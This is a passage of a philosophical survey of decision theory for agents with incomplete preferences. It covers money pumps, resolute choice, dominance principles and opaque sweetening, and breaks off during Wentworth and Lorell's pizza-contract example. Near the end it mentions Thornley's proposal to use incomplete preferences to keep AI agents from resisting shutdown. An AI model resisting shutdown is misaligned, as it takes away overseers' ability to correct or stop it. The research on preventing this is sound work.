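The failure shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can't always ignore an option just because it wouldn't choose it. If only research and accountancy are available, both are acceptable, but adding teaching makes research unacceptable without affecting accountancy. Under DSM, the student compares all three outcomes in spring, so they rule out research and choose accountancy.

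It is less clear whether the student has lost anything by taking the research post. They would never have chosen teaching in autumn. They would have chosen accountancy, which they don't prefer to research. They have failed to be opportunistic in Petersen's sense, but only compared with a plan that would have required them to act against their preferences in autumn.

This problem can't arise if preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, because any option that beats teaching would then also beat research. Petersen returns to transitive preferences in a later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, accepted by *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on the philosophy website PhilPeople, Petersen looks for the most permissive choice rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

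The DSM version of backward induction works even when the probability of a chance event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen's example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choices someone can predict. A predictor puts a large prize in a transparent box only if they expect that the agent, on seeing it, will leave a smaller prize behind, so the chance of seeing the large prize depends on the agent's plan.

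An agent that always prefers more money will take both prizes if it sees them. A sophisticated agent knows this, so it can't count on a plan to leave the smaller prize, even though having such a plan would make the large prize more likely. The theorem therefore covers only plans that the agent would carry out. Complete preferences wouldn't help, because an agent with them would also want both prizes.

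### How DSM compares with the Caprice Rule

For an agent with transitive preferences in a finite tree without chance events, DSM and the Caprice Rule allow the same outcomes, namely all the undominated ones. Any rule that allowed more would allow a dominated outcome. The proof about whole plans therefore supports the Caprice Rule as well.

DSM is more useful than the Caprice Rule after a mistake. If a student carelessly declines A and the only autumn jobs are in accountancy, at (0, 9) and (0, 8), the Caprice Rule allows none of the student's remaining options. DSM permits (0, 9), because condition (b) can exclude a plan only in favour of another plan that is acceptable now.

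The two rules can also disagree when preferences aren't transitive. In Bradley's example, the Caprice Rule permits giving the prize to Carol, since the teacher doesn't rank anyone above her. DSM forbids it, because the teacher ranks Carol equally with Bob, and ranks Ann above him. Anyone who finds it odd that Bob affects whether Carol may get the prize will count this against DSM.

Both rules require the agent to know which choices it may face, or at least their probabilities. Petersen has separate results for options that the agent failed to foresee. Petersen also argues that DSM doesn't in effect fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, though critics dispute this.

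The agent may not have to remember much. If there are no chance events, it can just remember the outcome it is aiming for. If it wants to remain free to change its mind, it also has to remember which other outcomes were acceptable at the start. If there are chance events, it has to remember a whole plan, or at least the parts it may still need.

Comparing every plan can take far more computation. Twenty successive choices between two options, without chance events, can lead to 1,048,576 different outcomes. Chance events make the number of plans grow much faster, because each plan has to say what the agent will do after each possible result. If a coin toss follows each choice between two options, there are 8 plans for two rounds, 128 for three, and more than two billion for five.

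Agents with complete preferences can usually work backwards through the same trees and keep only one best continuation at each point. An agent with incomplete preferences may have to keep several, because it can't yet tell which will be part of an acceptable plan.

The student could find a single acceptable plan with less effort by working backwards and breaking every tie with one fixed weight for love, such as 0.45. But this method can miss some of the plans that DSM permits. For example, no weight would lead the student to choose the job managing an orchestra's finances, at (4.5, 4.5), when accountancy at (0, 10) and music at (10, 0) were both available.

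## Whether an option already given up may guide a later choice

Both the Caprice Rule and DSM forbid a music student who turned down the accountancy job A in spring from taking the lower-paid job A- in autumn, even though A is no longer on offer. This conflicts with separability, which requires a choice to depend only on the options still available.

Suppose two students face the same autumn choice between the orchestra, B, and accountancy at the lower salary, A-. Both have a preferential gap between these jobs. One turned down A in spring, while the other never received an offer. Although the students now have the same preferences and the same options, the rules let the one without an earlier offer take either job but require the one who turned down A to join the orchestra.

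### Is it a sunk cost?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes the lost chance of A as a sunk cost, one that no later choice can recover. People usually go wrong with sunk costs by letting them outweigh a preference, as when someone who would rather leave a dull film stays because they paid for the ticket. A student who avoids A- because they once turned down A gives up nothing they prefer, so considering the past does them no harm. Gustafsson still objects, because he thinks the student has no reason in autumn to care about A, and so a rule that makes them act on it has no basis.

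But the student has to make the autumn choice somehow, and their preferences don't settle it. They could toss a coin or take whichever job comes first in the alphabet, and neither method has a better basis than considering that they gave up A. So there is nothing wrong with using the past to break a tie. The dispute is about whether breaking it any other way can be irrational.

In John Broome's version of the Abraham story, turning back at the foot of the mountain is worse than never having set out, so both rules forbid Abraham to turn back. Under these rules he must kill his son Isaac, because he could have saved him earlier without damaging the trust between them. If this seems monstrous, that may be because we think saving Isaac is simply better than obeying God, and don't really believe there is a gap between the two. But even if there is a gap, the damaged trust is a strange reason to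 go through with the killing.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

An agent is resolute if it follows a plan it has adopted even when it would choose differently without the plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this idea and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments:

| Version | What happens once the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
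| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to change its preferences to avoid a loss, the original ones were irrational |
| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan | People can still abandon their plans |
| Second-order | It keeps its preferences but also wants to be steadfast | That wish belongs among its overall preferences |
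| Fine-grained | It prefers outcomes that it reaches by keeping to the plan | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about keeping to it |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it doesn't prefer to follow the plan, departing from it isn't irrational |

Under the counter-preferential version, Gustafsson's academic with cyclic preferences would keep contract A by turning down C, which they prefer. Defenders argue that the plan is still worth following because of what it achieves. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes David Gauthier's condition that it is rational to keep a commitment if one expects one's life to go better as a result than it would have gone without any commitment. The academic meets this condition, since without a plan they would have paid to keep A. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the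 plan, but by the last offer the alternative to A is C, which the academic prefers.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how far Gauthier's reasoning goes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. By the afternoon, whether you get the money will already be settled, so drinking can only make you ill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that someone who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Others find this completely counter-intuitive.

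Revision and constraint have a further problem. If the academic can revise their preferences or constrain their later choices at the start, the decision tree should include this as an extra option. Gustafsson then supposes that the option has such a large downside that the academic won't use it, which leaves them with the original problem.

Gustafsson argues that if an agent must revise a gap in its preferences to avoid a loss, the gap was irrational. Such a revision might seem easier than others because filling a gap reverses no preference, and one could even say that the agent just hadn't compared the options until it had to choose. Gustafsson answers that not having compared two options is different from having a gap between them. He thinks of a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one compares them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored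 their sum. An agent has a gap if it would rank neither option at least as high as the other even after comparing them.

### When the plan only breaks ties

The student needs only the conservative version, since following a plan to join the orchestra never requires them to take something they like less. Gustafsson accepts that his objection to choosing against one's preferences doesn't apply here, and that his money-pump argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to keep to such plans.

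Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires agents to reject an option because of a better one they have already given up. In his example, an accountant plans to refuse all four of a recruiter's offers and keep A. At the last offer, they can still swap A for B-, a job with the less satisfying orchestra. They didn't prefer A to B- when they made the plan, and presumably ruled out B- only because they could have had B, the job with the better orchestra. B is no longer available at the last offer, so that reason no longer applies. Taking B- would make their earlier refusal of B look irrational, but Gustafsson thinks this has no bearing on whether it is rational to take B- now.

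Gauthier's condition doesn't help the student either. Without the plan they might have signed for A or ended up with A-, and they don't prefer B to either of these. So we can't say that keeping to the plan makes their life go better than it would have gone without one. The plan doesn't make them worse off, but we can see its benefit only if we compare the outcome with all the options they could have had.

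### Why a plan might have authority

Michael Bratman defends plans on other grounds. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes people as planning agents, whose earlier plans settle practical questions and guide their later actions. He thinks there is general rational pressure to keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it. *Rational Planning Agency* argues that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why one should keep to a plan in a particular case, and that the norms of planning also reflect what it takes to govern oneself over time. A student who gives up accountancy for music and then drifts back at a lower salary has arguably failed to govern themselves over time, even if neither choice was a mistake on its own. A sceptic could reply that people also govern themselves by changing their minds.

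Bratman also contrasts his view with McClennen's, on which the benefits of generally sticking to intentions can justify sticking to one in a particular case. Bratman restricts this justification to avoid "rule-worship", or following a rule for its own sake. He thinks the restricted view is better for reflective people, but conjectures that McClennen's might be better suited to designing AI planners with limited resources. The difference should matter less when the agent has a preferential gap between the options, because keeping to the plan then never means giving up something better.

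Broome (2001) gives plans less authority, arguing in *Are intentions reasons* that we can't create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. An intention requires us to act on it until we repudiate it, but we can repudiate it without a reason. So the student can't take A- while still intending to join the orchestra, but they can change their mind and then take it. This requirement would stop them from going back to accountancy absent-mindedly, but not deliberately.

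Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, objects that Broome's later theory can't explain how a rational person settles a choice between incommensurable options by an act of will. Its only requirement over time is a minimal one that makes forgetting irrational. Altner proposes, roughly, that new information should make us reconsider an intention only if it would have changed our overall assessment when we first deliberated. The student knew about A- in spring, so its arrival in autumn is no reason to reconsider. But if they learned in autumn that the orchestra was about to go bankrupt, they should reconsider.

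Altner's proposal is meant to keep agents to their plans, whereas the Caprice Rule and DSM are meant to keep them from dominated outcomes. Suppose the firm offers the student their original salary again in autumn. The student could now take A without losing anything, and both rules allow it, but on Altner's proposal an offer they had foreseen gives them no reason to reconsider their plan. If the student had instead declined A without any plan, Altner's proposal would not exclude A-, but both rules still would.

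### Forgotten, inherited and forced choices

Suppose the student loses their memory over the summer and is offered B and A- in autumn. If the rule depends on what actually happened, they could break it without being able to know. If it depends on what they remember, it permits them to take A-, and anyone could escape the rule by forgetting. Broome's requirement treats the forgetting as the fault, which seems fair to someone careless but not to someone with a head injury. A defender of the rules could instead say that the loss is real but blameless, as Thornley does when an agent doesn't know what offers are coming. A note saying "join the orchestra" would prevent the loss. The student could follow it without knowing the reason for it, since they don't prefer A- to B.

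Suppose a museum director turns down a painting, A, hoping to acquire a sculpture, B, and then retires. Their successor has the same preferences and can acquire either the sculpture or the same painting, now slightly damaged, A-. If the director is the agent, the successor never had a chance to get A and may take A-. If the museum is the agent, it may not take A-, because it turned down A. Changing directors doesn't make the museum any better off, so someone who objects to the student's loss because of its result should object here too. Bratman's appeal to self-governance gives a reason to treat the successor differently, but then the reason for following the rule isn't simply that it prevents dominated outcomes.

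If the student's parents secretly decline the job in the student's name, A was never available, so the rules allow A- in autumn. The case is less clear if the student means to sign but ticks the wrong box. A was available, so the rules exclude A- if the slip counts as a choice. A norm about plans would allow A-, because the student never planned to become a musician.

The rules also have no time limit. If the student turned down A at twenty and their preferences never change, they must still refuse A- at fifty when they can have B instead.

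### Two senses of "permissible"

Maximality permits the student to take A- in autumn. The Caprice Rule and DSM are stricter, and under them whether a choice is permissible also depends on what the student could have had earlier. When defenders argue that a plan only selects among options the agent was free to take, they must mean free under Maximality, because under the stricter rules the student was never free to decline A and then take A-.

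Defenders therefore need both senses, the weaker one to argue that the rule has no downside and the stricter one to argue that breaking it is a mistake. Using both is consistent, since a legal move in chess can still be a blunder. But a blunder leaves the player in a worse position than another legal move would have, whereas the student doesn't consider A- worse than B.

### Writing the history into the outcome

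We could keep separability and still exclude A- by treating "A- after turning down A" as a different outcome from A- alone. If the student prefers B to A- with this history, maximality alone rules out A-. The two students we began with would then face different options in autumn, so we wouldn't need a special rule to explain why they should choose differently.

Gustafsson discusses this as the fine-grained version of resolute choice. He objects that if we could distinguish outcomes however we liked, any sequence of choices could count as rational. He would treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. For example, someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefer mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options. These preferences need not be cyclic, because staying at home to avoid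 the mountains makes the person a coward, and they may reasonably care about that, so it is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. By the same test, the damaged trust between Abraham and Isaac is part of the outcome, but the bare fact that the student could once have had A is not, because Gustafsson sees no reason for the student to care about it in autumn.

The student might spend years brooding over the lost salary, but then our description of A- should have included the brooding from the start. If the gap between B and A- remains once we add it, the problem is unchanged. If the gap closes, the student prefers the orchestra, and maximality already excludes A-.

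Redescribing outcomes also weakens the defence of gaps. It protects the student by giving them a preference where they had none. It would also protect the academic with cyclic preferences, if they cared enough about keeping to their plan. Defenders of gaps would then lose the contrast they rely on, which is that agents with gaps can be protected by a plan without having to choose against a preference, while agents with cyclic preferences cannot.

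### What each side has to accept

Anyone who accepts separability must say that the student does nothing wrong by taking A- in autumn. They can follow Gustafsson and blame the decision to decline A, even when the student could confidently predict joining the orchestra. Otherwise, they must accept that two faultless choices can together produce a loss. In the long drift between professions, someone could then lose most of what they had without making a mistake.

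Those who reject separability must accept that people with the same preferences and options can face different requirements, and that Abraham is not permitted to turn back. They still have to answer Chang's challenge about merit pumps. Chang suggests in a note that McClennen's work on resolute choice might provide an answer. But the usual argument for resolute choice is that it makes things go better, and the student doesn't prefer B to A-.

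An intermediate position is possible, because Gustafsson concedes that the conservative approach conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement of rationality. A student could keep to such plans out of habit, and would then join the orchestra even though taking A- wouldn't have been irrational. The habit would prevent the loss as reliably as a requirement would. But it wouldn't answer Gustafsson's argument that the student should have signed in spring, because that argument depends on what they could rationally do in autumn, not on their habits. To resist the argument, they would have to reject another of its premises, such as the Irrationality of Single Sourings.

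## When later offers are uncertain

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the student knows in spring what the autumn offers will be. Wentworth objected to the Caprice Rule because real agents seldom know what they will be offered later. In his pizza example, he and Lorell can trade mushroom for anchovy, but they must decide without knowing whether they will later be able to trade anchovy for pepperoni. He also suspected that small decision trees make incomplete preferences look safer than they are, because such trees leave out most of the trades a real agent might face.

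Thornley replied that an agent doesn't need to know which offers will come, as long as it can assign probabilities to them. It can work out what it would do at each later choice point, then treat each current option as a lottery over the possible results.

### Treating an uncertain offer as a lottery

Suppose the student has a place in the orchestra for the autumn, and the accountancy firm offers them A in spring. The firm has a 50% chance of recruiting again in autumn, and if it does, it will offer A+. Let *p* be the probability that the student would then choose A+ over the orchestra. If the student declines A in spring, they get A+ with probability 0.5*p*, and B otherwise.

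In Thornley's example *p* is 0.2, so declining leads to A+ with a probability of 10% and to B with a probability of 90%. This lottery has an expected love-and-money score of (9, 1.1), compared with (0, 10) for signing. Declining scores lower than signing if love has a weight of 0.4 (4.26 against 6) and higher if love has a weight of 0.6 (5.84 against 4), so the student has a preferential gap between the two and may do either.

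Even a student who plans to accept any late offer has a gap between signing and declining here, because declining then gives them the same even chance of B or A+ as tossing a coin in autumn. They would prefer to decline only if their overall chance of getting A+ were at least 10/13, or about 77%. If the firm were 90% likely to return, declining with a plan to accept would be better than signing on every weighting, and the Caprice Rule would forbid signing. A smaller raise would require a higher probability of return, over 97% if late recruits earned only a tenth of a point more.

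The same method works for larger trees, and Petersen's theorems about DSM also allow for chance events with known probabilities. Options the agent has never thought of raise a separate problem.

### Never worse and sometimes better

One critic in the same discussion argued that signing is a dominated option even when the firm has only an even chance of returning:

| Plan | Firm returns | Firm doesn't return |
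|---|---|---|
| Sign | A | A |
| Decline, and accept any late offer | A+ | B |

If the firm returns, declining gives the student a better version of the same job. If it doesn't, declining gives them B, which they don't consider worse than A. The student may therefore regret signing but never has reason to regret declining.

Thornley answered by distinguishing two relations between lotteries. X *statewise dominates* Y if the agent weakly prefers X's outcome to Y's in every state and strictly prefers it in at least one. X *statewise pseudodominates* Y if in every state the agent either weakly prefers X's outcome to Y's or has a gap between them, and in at least one state it strictly prefers X's. Declining statewise pseudodominates signing but doesn't statewise dominate it, because the agent has a gap between B and A.

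Thornley thinks that a capable agent will prefer one lottery to another if the first statewise dominates the second. He doesn't think the same about pseudodominance, because a preferential gap between two outcomes is different from indifference. If the firm doesn't return, signing gives the student more money than the orchestra would, and an agent following a rule based on pseudodominance ignores that advantage.

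The critic also complained that Thornley had turned the rest of the tree into a new option and given the agent a new preference about it. If an agent can have any preferences about intermediate stages, we can't infer anything about how it should choose at them. But Thornley's agent doesn't care about intermediate stages in themselves. Its preferences between lotteries depend only on the final outcomes and their probabilities. In the love-and-money model, those preferences come from the same scores and weights as before.

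### A cycle of four lotteries

Thornley's other argument is that an agent that always prefers the pseudodominating lottery will have cyclic preferences. We can show this with one coin toss and slightly better and worse versions of both careers:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Why the agent would have to prefer it to the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B | Better on heads, gap on tails |
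| B- or A+ | B- | A+ | Gap on heads, better on tails |
| A for certain | A | A | Better on heads, gap on tails |
| A- or B+ | A- | B+ | Gap on heads, better than B on tails |

The last lottery pseudodominates B, so the agent ends up back where it began. The critic suspected that Thornley had matched the states differently for each comparison, but the same coin can be used for all four comparisons.

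In the love-and-money model, A has totals of 6 and 4, and B has totals of 4 and 6. The lottery over B- and A+ has expected totals of 5.1 and 4.9, and the lottery over A- and B+ has expected totals of 4.9 and 5.1. The student therefore has a gap at every step, and no cycle arises.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject the same requirement, which they call Strict Statewise Maximality. Their cycle needs only A, A+ and B, with three equally likely states:

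| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 gives a better outcome than G2 in state 1, and the agent has a preferential gap between their outcomes in each of the other two states, so it would have to prefer G1 to G2. For similar reasons, it would have to prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. Yet all three gambles give the same chances of the same outcomes.

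An agent that adopted this requirement to avoid missing a raise would become vulnerable to a forcing money pump, as Gustafsson's academic is. So the student's possible regret about signing doesn't reliably show whether signing is irrational.

### Hare's two boxes

A weaker principle avoids these cycles. Even if an agent needn't prefer an option that never turns out worse than another, it may seem that rationality can't require the agent to prefer the other. Doody calls this the *Never Worse Principle* in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, and shows how it conflicts with other plausible principles in *opaque sweetening*, a puzzle that Hare introduced.

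Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a voucher for a skiing holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday. You have a gap between the holidays, and adding $20 to either one wouldn't make you prefer it to the other. You can see that the larger box has $20 attached. Do you have to choose that box?

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
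| Larger box without $20 | Skiing | Beach |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

1. Without the $20, both boxes give the same chances of the same holidays, so you should be indifferent between them. Doody calls this principle Neutrality.
2. The larger box is better with the $20 than without it, however the coin landed. By the Strict Dominance Principle, you should prefer it with the $20.
3. If you prefer one option to a second and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third. You should therefore prefer the larger box with $20 to the regular box.
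4. But whichever way the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the regular one. The Never Worse Principle says that you aren't required to prefer the larger box.

Anyone who allows preferential gaps has to give up at least one of these principles. Miriam Schoenfield defends a version of the Never Worse Principle, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Hare, Rabinowicz and Ralf Bader favour principles closer to Neutrality.

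One argument for the Never Worse Principle is that you may adopt the attitude you would have if you knew all the facts, an idea Hare calls Deferentialism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limits of Kindness* illustrates it with a rescue. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one particular person in three hours and another in two and a half. On this view, you may still have no preference when you don't know which of them you could save sooner.

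Francis and Gustafsson object that you can't always defer in this way. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know you won't be indifferent between their results once you see how the coin lands, but you should be indifferent between the gambles now. A defender of Deferentialism would have to explain why you may defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference.

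Doody argued in 2019 that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle. But he thinks the rival view has problems too. Suppose you can either pay $2.50 for the larger box or roll a die. If the die lands on 1, you get the regular box. Otherwise, you get the larger box for free. Rolling gives a better outcome than paying with a probability of 5/6, and there is a preferential gap between the outcomes the rest of the time, so rolling pseudodominates paying.

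If you compare only overall chances, however, you should pay. Both options give an even chance of either holiday, but paying leaves you with $17.50 of the $20, while rolling the die leaves you with $16.67 on average. Doody finds it hard to see how rationality could require you to pay for something that you would probably get for free and that you wouldn't prefer to what you would get otherwise.

He shows that this verdict is hard to avoid, even without Neutrality. His main replacement for it applies only if there is no gap between the outcomes of two options in any single state. In that case, if the expected gains from choosing either option instead of the other are equal, you should be indifferent. Together with dominance and transitivity principles, this supports the following ranking:

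1. the larger box for $2.50;
2. the regular box with $17;
3. the regular box with a 5/6 chance of $20.25;
4. the die roll.

A 5/6 chance of $20.25 is worth $16.875 to someone who values money linearly, so it is slightly worse than $17. By transitivity, you must prefer paying to rolling the die. That preference contradicts even a weakened Never Worse Principle, which applies only to options that are also likely to be better.

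### Looking only at the chances

Stochastic dominance generalizes the reason to take the $20. One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. A gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails. The larger box with $20 stochastically dominates the regular box in the same way.

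Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that agents should use this relation even when some outcomes aren't comparable. Francis and Gustafsson support its verdict on opaque sweetening with an argument about apples, oranges and poison. They assume transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which says that an agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Consider these gambles, again with three equally likely states:

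| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only in which of two states brings poison and which brings a fruit. Both fruits are better than poison in every respect, so the agent has no gap between poison and either fruit. It should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so between G1 and G4. These two differ only in which of states 1 and 2 brings the apple and which brings the orange, so the agent shouldn't care about that either, even though it has a gap between apples and oranges. This means that it should prefer the sweetened gamble in Hare's puzzle.

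The usual definition of stochastic dominance needs a correction when preferences are incomplete. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives an example that he credits to Jeffrey Sanford Russell. One lottery gives slightly more than a 2/3 chance of (2, 2), and otherwise (0, 0). Another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The usual definition counts the first lottery as dominant, although an agent that mainly wanted to avoid getting nothing could reasonably prefer the second. Under the corrected definition, one lottery dominates another if we can match up equal portions of their probability so that the agent weakly prefers the dominant lottery's outcome in every pair, and strictly prefers it in at least one. The larger box still counts as dominant, because we can match each holiday with the same holiday plus $20.

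For the student who might get a late offer, neither plan stochastically dominates the other. Signing gives a higher chance of something at least as good as A, and declining gives a higher chance of something at least as good as A+. Stochastic dominance therefore doesn't rule out signing, as Thornley said.

### Preferring a gamble to a job when neither outcome is better

Suppose the student can take the job managing the orchestra's finances, with scores of (4.5, 4.5), or join a scheme that tosses a coin to assign them to accountancy (A) or music (B). They have a gap between the finance job and each career. But the scheme's expected score is (5, 5), which totals 5 on every weighting, compared with 4.5 for the finance job. In the love-and-money model, the student therefore prefers the scheme to the finance job, although they don't prefer either career to that job.

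This violates *Negative Dominance*, the principle that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The principle is weaker than the Never Worse Principle because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other, not just the outcomes in the same state. It doesn't rule out preferring the other box to the regular one, since skiing with $20 is better than skiing without it.

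Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* defends Negative Dominance with the example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and has a preferential gap between some ways of trading one for the other. A coin toss will either give her four matchsticks and take two marbles, or give her four marbles and take two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has. On average she gains one of each, but Lederman points out that this average ignores how the gains and losses are combined. She would have the same average if the toss either gave her four of each or took two of each. He asks what could explain her preferring the original toss to what she has if she doesn't value coin tosses in themselves.

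Yet two other principles imply that Mira should prefer it. *Unidimensional Expectations* says that if she values both goods linearly and is neutral about risk, she should be indifferent between a gamble over only one of them and its average result. *Independence* says that her preference between two gambles shouldn't change if we mix each of them with the same third gamble in the same proportions. In the following steps, (4, -2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles:

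1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (-4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, -4).
3. Improve (-4, 0) to (-4, 4), and (0, -4) to (4, -4). She now prefers the die roll to what she has.
4. Two of the results, (-4, 4) and (0, 4), both give her four marbles and average (-2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, -4), both give her four matchsticks and average (4, -2).
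5. By Unidimensional Expectations and Independence, the improved die roll is as good to her as an even chance of (-2, 4) or (4, -2), which is the original game. So she prefers the game to what she has.

Mira can't make any trade-offs, but Lederman proves that the conflict also arises for agents with a limited range of exchange rates, like the student. He shows that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance if we give up Independence. It is also consistent with Independence if we give up Unidimensional Expectations, but he thinks a rational agent could satisfy that principle.

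Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. In their example, a job offer comes with a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly could prefer the fixed package because it beats the gamble's average on both counts, even if they don't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible packages. This seems a good answer to Lederman's question, because the preference comes from the same concerns for money and holidays that leave their preferences incomplete.

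Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, extend the conflict to choices that affect several people. Suppose two lives, *a* and *b*, are incomparable, and *a+* is slightly better than *a*. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets *a* and which gets *b*. Another gives both people *a+* on heads and both *b* on tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, but no outcome of it seems better overall than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues use the conflict to argue against incomparability, but they think its defenders would do best to give up Negative Dominance.

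### Which options count as dominated

These principles disagree about which of the student's options, and which of Hare's boxes, count as dominated:

| Option | Statewise dominance | Pseudodominance | Stochastic dominance | Expected totals on every weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing for A, if the firm has an even chance of returning with A+ | No | Yes | No | No |
| The regular box, if the larger one has an extra $20 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
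| The finance job, if a coin toss between A and B is available | No | No | No | Yes |

The Never Worse Principle conflicts with every "Yes" in the last two rows, while Negative Dominance conflicts only with the "Yes" about the finance job. Thornley states the Caprice Rule in terms of a set of utility functions, so his extension to uncertain offers gives the verdicts in the last column. If the firm were 90% likely to return, signing would count as dominated in that column too, but it still wouldn't be dominated under statewise or stochastic dominance.

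The last column also makes the Caprice Rule stricter when the tree has no chance event. If A, B and the finance job are all available, and the student's plan may include tossing a coin, the student can create the scheme themselves. The Caprice Rule then forbids the finance job, as Weatherson's stricter rule already did.

Pseudodominance leads to cycles, and statewise dominance alone would let you turn down the $20 in Hare's puzzle. Choosing between the last two columns is harder, because it means deciding whether to keep Independence or Negative Dominance. Giving up Independence creates a problem for an agent that makes choices between chance events. In the theory that Lederman uses to show that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance, Mira has no preference between keeping what she has and a coin toss that decides whether she gambles for matchsticks or for marbles. This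 remains true if every prize comes with a small bonus of both. She could therefore refuse to play before the toss, although after it she would want to play whichever game it picked.

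## Whether an agent would gain by completing its preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated options by following a rule such as the Caprice Rule, but it could also fill its gaps. In 2019 Wentworth saw no need for that, because an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers can keep its gaps without being exploited. By 2023 he had changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that such an agent can do better by its original preferences if it fills its gaps. They credit the argument to the AI researcher Nate Soares.

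### Passing up a certain gain

The argument began as a dispute about markets, which Soares reconstructs in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Someone offers two trades to a market made up of Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first trade and Bob refuses the second. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents needn't act like a single agent. Nobody can pump money out of this market, but by refusing both trades it misses a sure gain of two peppers.

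Soares replied that capable traders would accept both trades. That leaves Alice with two more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before, so Alice can give Bob a pepper and both end up better off. They could gain even without side payments. Suppose they will get one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. They get nothing if each vetoes any loss, but each gains $499,999.50 on average if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes.

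Wentworth answered that many systems never make such deals. A pancreas and a thalamus, for example, don't negotiate over energy. Soares agreed that this describes many existing systems, but expected powerful AI systems to take free gains. Neither pursued the matter until Thornley entered a contest with a proposal for using incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. Wentworth then worked out the argument with Lorell.

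### The pizza contract

In their pizza example, Wentworth and Lorell make a swap only if both of them prefer the new topping. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. They give the toppings in between these utilities:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Together they behave like an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Wentworth vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy because it would take him from 2 to 1, and Lorell vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni because it would take him from 3 to 2.

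They could sign a contract in which Wentworth gives up the first veto and Lorell gives up the second. If the two swaps come up one after the other, they will move from mushroom to pepperoni and each gain 1. But the swaps might come up on separate occasions, and one might come up more often. Suppose that over 70 evenings, they start with mushroom on 20 and can swap it for anchovy, and start with anchovy on the other 50 and can swap it for pepperoni.

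| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Lorell's total | Wentworth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 50 | 0 | 170 | 90 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 50 | 160 | 170 |
| Wentworth gives up his veto, and Lorell does so with probability 0.4 (averages) | 0 | 50 | 20 | 190 | 110 |

Lorell would lose by simply giving up the veto, so they randomize the contract. They try to choose probabilities that keep the frequency of anchovy unchanged. The only effect is then to replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want.

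To find these probabilities, they first work out what would happen if both always gave up their vetoes.

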